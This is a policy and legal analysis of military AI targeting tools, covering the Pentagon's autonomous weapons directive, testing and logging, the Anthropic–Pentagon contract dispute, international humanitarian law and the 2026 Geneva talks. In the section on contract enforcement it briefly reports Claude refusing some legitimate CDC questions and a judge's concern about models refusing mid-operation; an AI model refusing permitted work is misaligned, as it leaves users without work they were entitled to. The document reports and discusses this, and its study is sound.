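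DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review process under its autonomous weapons directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

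### One recognition model, three sets of duties

Suppose the Pentagon uses one recognition model in three ways, and in each case the model labels the same lorry a missile launcher.

| Use of the model | Who selects the lorry | Testing under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSS shows the label to an analyst, and an officer orders a strike | A person | None, if MSS is not a weapon system | No |
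| An attack drone shows the label to its operator, who selects the lorry | A person | Yes | No |
| An attack drone searches a valley and hits anything it labels a launcher | The software | Yes | Yes, twice |

The directive is stricter about the third case because no person can catch a wrong label there. But a headquarters can put such an error into a list of a thousand targets, while a drone that mistakes milk tankers for launchers does so one at a time.

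The first row of the table depends on an exclusion for "systems that are not weapon systems". The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes the related equipment and services a weapon needs to work. A lawyer could argue that software passing targets straight to a rocket launcher fits that definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the Pentagon settle the matter by treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that advises on targets belongs.

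Which of the other two rows a system falls into can depend on a setting. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operator still decides on each attack. A planned autonomous mode would make such a drone subject to senior review, even if crews seldom used that mode.

A commander might also send drones against a particular tank formation that scatters before they arrive. The directive does not specify whether drones that then hunt down single tanks are still attacking the group the commander selected.

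### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption, but also calls for reliable and controllable systems and for standard testing methods within 120 days.

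The 90 days ended on 3 September. In mid-September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's policy, and no revised text seems to have appeared since. A change does not have to be made public immediately, because the law only requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days.

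A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that hurried changes could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations, which the current directive does not clearly cover.

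### The January 2026 strategy and the staff cuts

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 had already changed the Pentagon's priorities. It calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work around what AI can now do and gets the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. According to the strategy, moving too slowly is more dangerous than deploying imperfectly aligned AI.

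A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" requires officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clause prevents suppliers from forbidding any military use that the law allows. The Pentagon's policies are a weaker limit than they may seem, because the secretary can change a directive without a vote in Congress.

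The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff who check such systems. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink from 94 people to 46. The office is independent of the programmes that buy weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, it sets the standards for realistic tests and decides what data to collect once a weapon is in use. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work there, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year and get new systems to the troops faster.

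The staff who work to prevent civilian deaths were cut even more. Former members told the news organisation ProPublica that about 200 people had done this work across the department and that around 90 percent of the effort was gone, which would leave about 20 people. Hegseth has long argued that restrictive rules put American troops at risk.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that these cuts make it harder to verify that AI systems work as promised and do not cause excessive harm to civilians. It also doubts that the Pentagon can always get the data it needs from the companies that own the software.

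The Pentagon's case has some merit. Slow approval can keep a retrained model from the troops, as Pierson complained, and the armed services also run their own tests. But a service that wants a system has a reason to judge it favorably, which is why Congress created an independent office. The Pentagon sees the savings in money and time immediately, but may not discover a missed fault until a war.

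### What a useful test would record

A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance in particular conditions. If a model is right on 95 percent of 900 desert images and 20 percent of 100 snow images, its overall accuracy is 87.5 percent. Testers therefore need to report errors separately for each terrain, season, sensor and type of object, and to state how common real targets were in the test.

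To show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent, a model has to get about 300 trials in a row right, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Four terrains, five types of object and three sensors make 60 combinations, so testing each one to this standard takes about 18,000 trials, and more if the model makes an error in any of them. Testers could run fewer trials by concentrating on the combinations a unit expects to meet, as long as the approval covers only those.

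A model's score is also weak evidence of how well a headquarters will perform with it. To measure that, testers would have to give the same cases to analysts alone, to the software alone and to analysts using the software, under the time limits of a real operation. The cases should include outdated database entries, because a test made up only of images could not have revealed the kind of error behind the Minab strike.

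Retraining a model makes part of its test results obsolete. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. Smaller changes still require tests that the safety features work as before. If developers retrain a model every week, each change may look too small to count as substantial, but after a year the model may behave quite differently from the approved version. Comparing each new version with the approved one, not just with the previous week's, would reveal this.

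Investigators also need logs to reconstruct a strike. A complete log would keep the original image, the model version, the model's score and threshold, the date of every database record, the warnings shown on screen, and who approved what and when. For a language model, it should also include the question and the passages the software retrieved, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

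Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that a small change in the input can greatly change a statistical AI system's output. He also said it is hard to establish afterwards how a complex system arrived at a recommendation. Saving the inputs and the model version at least lets investigators run the case again.

Very little about the testing of MSS is public. Published figures cover its users, cost and speed, and Katrina Manson reported in 2024 that Maven's recognition models were about 60 percent accurate. The Pentagon does not appear to have published error rates by terrain, a test of analysts working with the software, or the results of any retest. Some of that secrecy is justified, such as for tests with decoys, but it is less clear why the Pentagon could not publish how many tests it ran, who ran them and whether the software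 passed.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The clause on "any lawful use" led to the year's biggest dispute over military AI. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use the company's language model, Claude, for purposes including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks about using Claude on the Pentagon's general AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not foreseen how much AI could reveal about Americans by combining data.

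On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no company would have a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or, on the grounds that Claude was essential, use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government.

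Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had no evidence of any plan to do so and had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo, and its officials were still negotiating with Anthropic the day after the designation. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order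 to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

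The Washington ruling does not cancel the Californian one because the two designations rest on separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported on the day of an earlier Washington order that the wider ban was still blocked, although the Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the order had undone a Californian injunction.

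In late 2026, the Pentagon is allowed to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain under one law but not the other, and the wider ban has no force unless a higher court restores it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

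### What a contract can enforce

Anthropic could not have enforced its two limits by technical means. The California court found it undisputed that the company cannot see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, or change or switch off a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic would learn that an officer had broken the terms only if somebody told the company or the press. It could then sue or decline to supply the next model, but the existing one would keep working.

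A company can build a limit into a model by training it to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused to answer some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Katsas may have had wartime refusals of this kind in mind, and they would not require the company to have access to the system. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, and can check for refusals as well as mistakes.

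The two limits would also not have restricted most targeting work. Ranking targets or summarising intelligence for an officer who makes the decision is not mass surveillance of Americans, and it is not autonomous warfare as the terms are usually understood. The checks on a target list in MSS would have been the same if both sides had signed Anthropic's version of the contract. The Congressional Research Service says that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon.

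The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander must know in advance what a tool will do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. If so, this arrangement would be unworkable in combat. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may keep control over lawful military uses of a vital product.

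Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons described a limit of the product, and testing could confirm or refute it. A crane maker likewise states the heaviest load its crane can lift, and nobody regards this as a veto over construction. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was different because it concerned what the government should be allowed to do, even with software that works perfectly.

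Suppliers should be free to say what their products cannot safely do and to refuse a sale. But they are poorly placed to set general limits on the use of force, because nobody elected them and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor with fewer objections. Limits that should apply to every model the Pentagon buys have to come from Congress, which can also require reports that suppliers never see.

The presidential memorandum of June, by contrast, directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

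### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for 2024 requires notice of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires a yearly report until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 adds legal reviews to that report and deals with notifying Congress of waivers, according to AGORA's database entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

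All three provisions concern autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could comply fully without reporting anything about MSS. The Congressional Research Service found in April that Congress had not legislated on the military's use of AI models or on their reliability. The service listed options for Congress, such as writing the directive's requirements into law, demanding more notifications or withholding money for certain uses. Putting the directive into law would stop a defense secretary from weakening it without Congress, but the law would not cover decision support unless Congress also widened the directive's scope.

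Witnesses at the 16 September hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that cannot pass bills, focused on this gap. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the time or information to object. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that faster targeting makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement. Logs of how long reviewers spent on a target and what they opened would help show whether they did, and Congress could require such logs without defining autonomous weapons.

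### Britain, NATO, Israel and the European Union

Britain's rules have a wider scope. Its defence ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) applies to military AI in general, including decision support, and sets the level of approval according to the risk. A British targeting system would therefore need a risk assessment even if it did not fire weapons itself, though the ministry largely checks its own compliance. British policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

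In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability. The principles commit the allies politically, but each country applies them under its own law, and NATO has no power to inspect a member's targeting software. Two allies can therefore share a map in the Maven Smart System (MSS) while testing the system to different standards.

Israel has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Outsiders also lack the test results and the orders behind the two-step approval its military describes, so they can't check whether the software had to reach a certain accuracy before the army used it in Gaza.

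The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for many risky civilian systems, including some that the police use, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private company. Poland's purchase of Maven for its armed forces therefore falls outside the Act. The exemption would not cover the same software if the Polish police used it to rank suspects.

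## International law and the negotiations over human control

International humanitarian law has no rule specifically for decision-support systems. When a headquarters acts on a target nominated by Maven Smart System, the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan, approve and carry out the attack. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* explains that those people, not the system, must comply with the law. How much they must find out before relying on the system's output is less settled.

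### Doubt about a nominated target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains most of the detailed targeting rules. If an attacker is unsure whether a school, a house or another normally civilian object is being used for military action, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not. A similar rule covers people whose civilian status is in doubt. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Just Security points out that the Pentagon's manual on the law of war also contains a presumption that schools are civilian.

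The treaty does not set a threshold for doubt, and a confidence score cannot supply one because it does not show who is using the object now.

The law applies to each attack separately, so an accuracy figure for a whole list, such as the 90 percent reported for Lavender, doesn't resolve doubt about whether a particular person is a lawful target. An officer can't use that figure to justify skipping a review of that person's file.

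The presumption would probably not have saved the school in Minab. It helps only if the attacker knows that an object is normally civilian, but the database listed the building as a naval facility, so staff who trusted the entry had no doubt about its status. For a DSS, the duty to verify targets is therefore the more important protection, because it applies even when all the information in the target folder is consistent.

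An attack can be unlawful even if it was an honest mistake. According to Just Security's analysis, a strike on a civilian object breaches the rule of distinction on its face, but the United States considers an attack lawful if the commander reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. Whether that belief was reasonable depends largely on what the staff checked. Failing to take feasible steps to verify a target is a separate breach.

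### When a check becomes feasible

A 1996 protocol on landmines defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A check can therefore be obligatory for one target and optional for another. Staff cannot wait for tomorrow's satellite pass if a launcher will drive away in ten minutes, but they can check a recent image and a street map when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for decades. Just Security finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible, because the site was fixed and unclassified satellite images showed its conversion to a school.

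Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot excuse missing checks by pointing to time pressure it created. This is persuasive for a planned opening attack, where the attacker chooses both the date and the length of the target list. But surprise can have military value, and a crew under missile fire did not choose the pace. The pressure comes from the enemy if waiting an hour would let a launcher fire, but from the attacker's own schedule if waiting would only shorten the first day's target list.

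Faster software also makes more checks feasible, which increases its users' legal obligations. If a program can compare 1,000 database entries with maps and school websites overnight, a headquarters that has the program can hardly call the comparison impractical.

According to the ICRC, users must never base a legal assessment solely on the output of a decision support system, and must cross-check that output against all other reasonably available intelligence. Viewing the same record on a second screen would not meet that requirement.

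### Why a harm estimate is not a proportionality judgement

Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack will kill, and the ICRC accepts such an estimate as one source of information for the commander. The estimate cannot replace the proportionality judgement, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage, because it covers only the harm. Five expected deaths might be excessive in an attack on a lorry carrying army rations but not in one on a launcher about to fire on a city. The limits of 15 or 20 civilians that Israeli officers described also fail to account for a particular strike's military advantage if staff apply them automatically, because they were set before anyone knew what that strike would achieve.

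A single casualty estimate can also hide the option of waiting. Suppose software predicts an average of two civilian deaths for each of two strikes. In the first building, two people are certain to be at home. The second has a 90 percent chance of being empty and a 10 percent chance of sheltering 20 people, which also averages two deaths (0.1 × 20). An officer who sees only the average has no reason to wait, even though watching the door of the second building for an hour might remove most of the risk.

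Models can make other kinds of harm easier to foresee. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon (2026) gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without a model, a commander might know only that a strike would cause a blackout of uncertain length. Software that simulates the grid could estimate how long the power would be out and which hospitals and water pumps would stop. The legal rule stays the same, but a commander who has seen that forecast can no longer call the harm unforeseeable.

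The same model can miss serious harm if its data is incomplete. Geairon notes that databases often omit improvised repairs and the informal ways people get aid. If a city's official water network has already failed and residents depend on private wells with electric pumps, a model of the official network will show little further damage from a blackout.

Two legal scholars warn against leaving the judgement to such models. Dorsey argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026) that over-reliance on them can push aside the qualitative reasoning that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Taylor Woodcock concluded that DSS could not make contextual, value-based judgements, according to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023). Technical progress could weaken Woodcock's argument, since a current language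 model can write a fluent case for or against a strike. The ICRC's argument that the law assigns the decision to a person who can answer for it is less vulnerable to such progress, because it does not depend on what machines can do.

### Whether a DSS needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Blanchard and Bruun write that autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but that it is less clear whether a decision support system does, especially if it is only a software component of a larger system.

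The ICRC argues that a decision support system (DSS) built into a weapon is part of a means of warfare, and that a DSS that influences how forces use weapons is part of a method of warfare. It wants states to repeat the legal review whenever a change alters the system's function or effects, and to consider how users behave, including their automation bias. For all other DSS involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it recommends a legal review at least as a matter of policy.

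Taken literally, the phrase "influences how forces use weapons" could cover a weather forecast. A narrower test would cover only software whose output can change which object a force attacks or which weapon it uses. That would include Lavender and the weapon rankings in MSS but not payroll software. Reviewers of MSS could then have asked what happens when a target record is ten years old, and whether users know that the software does not check for this. The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders might still not learn the answers.

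### A moratorium, new rules or existing law

The ICRC's "human-centred approach" to decision support systems (DSS) focuses on the people an attack may affect and on the duties of those who use the systems. The ICRC does not seek a general ban on DSS and would let machines carry out technical tasks. But it would exclude DSS from nuclear command and control and bar them from supplying target profiles directly to weapons that attack people autonomously.

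Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It argues that armies are adopting the software faster than anyone can test it, which leaves commanders without the information they need to anticipate its effects. The moratorium would last until states could ensure, among other things, reliable data and meaningful human control.

Article 36, an advocacy organisation named after the treaty provision, takes a similar position. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until new international rules are in place. Those rules would prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and let people refuse the use of their personal data in such systems. This right would matter most for a system like Lavender, which relied on data about phones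 and contacts.

The moratorium's effect depends on how "basis" is defined. If a recognition model draws a box around a launcher and an analyst then confirms it from three other sources, it is debatable whether AI was the basis for the strike. If it was, a moratorium would force Ukraine to stop using its Avengers software while it is being invaded. Otherwise, a headquarters might comply just by adding another document to each target folder. A workable moratorium would need a standard for how much independent evidence is enough.

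A moratorium could also prevent uses that protect civilians. The ICRC suggests software that tracks where civilians are and alerts troops to them, recognises protective emblems, or helps planners choose a less destructive weapon. Guyot and Moyes reply that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm people have suffered, and that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. They are right about the evidence, because no published comparison shows that a DSS has reduced civilian deaths. But their objection applies best to software that generates targets, and is not a reason to switch off a program that only warns staff that a building on their list has become a school.

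Russia contends that existing IHL already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to a new treaty. If they apply the same reasoning to DSS, Minab partly supports them, because the duty to verify a target already existed and better compliance might have saved the school. But that duty does not specify how old a target record may be, and no treaty clearly requires armies to log what a reviewer saw. New rules could settle such points without replacing existing law, and the ICRC wants new rules only where existing law needs reinforcement.

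### What a person needs in order to have control

Negotiators often argue about the adjective in front of "human control". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) calls for "meaningful" control. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement. In the Geneva talks, the chair circulated a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that, like the American wording, sets no minimum. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

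The more detailed proposals can be compared by what they would give the person who approves a strike.

| Proposal | Information | Time | Authority to refuse | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Other available intelligence, and the age of the data | Deliberate pauses in planning | An interface that lets users challenge outputs | A visible link from inputs to outputs, and reviews after use |
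| Human Rights Watch | Reliable, lawfully collected data and explainable outputs | Speed and scale within human mental capacity | A deliberate decision, with no automation in practice | Traceable systems and public disclosure |
| Guyot and Moyes | Something other than AI as the primary basis | No specific demand | Meaningful human judgement and control | Traceable systems and disclosure of any harm |

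Suppose an officer personally approves every strike, has half an hour for each and may refuse any without penalty. The software logs every click. But the officer sees only a summary of a database that lists a clinic as an ammunition depot, and has no access to recent images or public maps.

This arrangement could satisfy a standard that asks only for a human decision on each attack. It gives the officer time, authority and a complete log of who approved each strike, yet the officer will probably approve the strike on the clinic. The arrangement fails under the ICRC's proposal because the officer can't compare the output with anything else. It also fails Human Rights Watch's requirement of reliable data.

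Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision support system can in effect become an autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. Dorsey and Bo (2025) similarly argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The officer in the example, however, lacks the data to object and is not simply passive.

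Commanders cannot inspect every source themselves and have always relied on their staff. A practical minimum would be that someone with the power to stop the strike, possibly an analyst, has examined evidence that did not come from the system's own records.

### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on "a set of elements of an instrument". The group's mandate, recorded in a UN (2025) document, left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN (2026) transcript.

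Many governments wanted the next step to be a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes a proposal from 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

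The parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

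Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger result. JURIST blames opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) also attributes the collapse to Russian objections. The CCW works by consensus, so one state's objection was enough to block a stronger result. The group must also draft the new text by consensus, so the same state can block it again in 2028.

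The mandate covers lethal autonomous weapon systems, so it excludes most decision support systems, because a person still selects the target. Sowemimo (2026) notes that the American definition of autonomous weapons also excludes the kind of targeting software that Israel reportedly used in Gaza.

Some systems are near the boundary of what the talks cover. A Patriot battery would fall within them in automatic mode but probably not in manual mode. A new rule could also affect decision support systems indirectly. If states banned autonomous weapons that attack people, as the ICRC wants, a system that scores people could not lawfully send its results straight to such a weapon, but it could still send them to an officer who has 20 seconds to approve each name.

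Blanchard and Bruun considered whether states should add decision support systems (DSS) to the talks on autonomous weapons. This would build on a decade of work on human control, but DSS have so many uses that diplomats would have to pick a narrow group of systems or discuss them all superficially. A separate forum could deal with surveillance and data quality, though it would need time to build expertise and might produce rules that conflict with those for weapons. If states left DSS to general talks on military AI, they would keep their flexibility but probably agree on little of practical use. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process. The expert group's new two-year mandate strengthens the case for one, since the group is unlikely to have time for a second subject.

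### The UN's separate track and the 2026 summit

The UN General Assembly deals with military AI more broadly. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A second resolution, in December 2025, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. This work clearly covers decision support systems, but the resolutions do not bind states, and the exchanges were not treaty negotiations.

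A group of governments also holds summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of 20 principles, according to Reuters. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

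The declaration is not legally binding, so the lack of American support matters mainly as a sign of how little the leading military powers are willing to promise. Human Rights Watch criticises the summits' vague use of "responsibility", which it thinks may obscure states' existing duties. A commitment to disclose how often reviewers reject target nominations would be more modest but easier to verify.

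Three days after the Geneva decision, the president of the ICRC told the UN Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put hostilities beyond human control, in the words of the statement's title (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*). That wording, unlike the Geneva mandate's, is broad enough to include decision support systems.

### Who answers for a shared error

In a case like Minab, an intelligence agency leaves a building's record out of date, a military command approves the strike without checking the record, and a supplier's software displays it without a warning. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem". The outcome results from decisions by many people at different times, so it is hard to hold any one of them accountable.

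The state's responsibility is the simplest part. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies both act on its behalf, so it remains responsible even if one misled the other. It also has a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, even unconfirmed ones. Victims may still have no court where they can claim compensation, and Human Rights Watch wants states to create accessible ways to obtain it.

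Individual criminal liability is much harder to establish. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent. An analyst who forgot to update a record did not intend to attack a school. Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but this rule is of little use if no subordinate committed a crime. The UN mission's finding that officers knew of a substantial risk at Minab is therefore important, because it describes something worse than carelessness.

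American military law also punishes negligent dereliction of duty, but according to Just Security, that offence applies only to uniformed service members. A targeting officer who skipped a required check could face a court martial, but neither a civilian analyst who left the record unchanged nor the engineer who designed the screen could be charged with that offence. The last person to handle the target may therefore face the greatest legal risk, even if others had a better chance of preventing the mistake.

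Suppliers are the hardest to hold accountable. Human Rights Watch cites the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in conflict zones, but the principles are not binding. American courts largely protect contractors that build military equipment to specifications the government has approved, provided they warned the government of dangers they knew about. A supplier that knew users mistakenly expected its software to catch outdated records, and did not correct that belief, would have a weaker defense than one that had told users in writing to check the records themselves.

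Armed forces could settle much of this before a strike by naming one office that must confirm the age of each record and one officer who must reject any target without that confirmation. A later inquiry could then examine whether they had carried out those duties. Investigators would also need the logs because, as Geairon points out, establishing liability depends on tracing how people interpreted and weighed the information they had.
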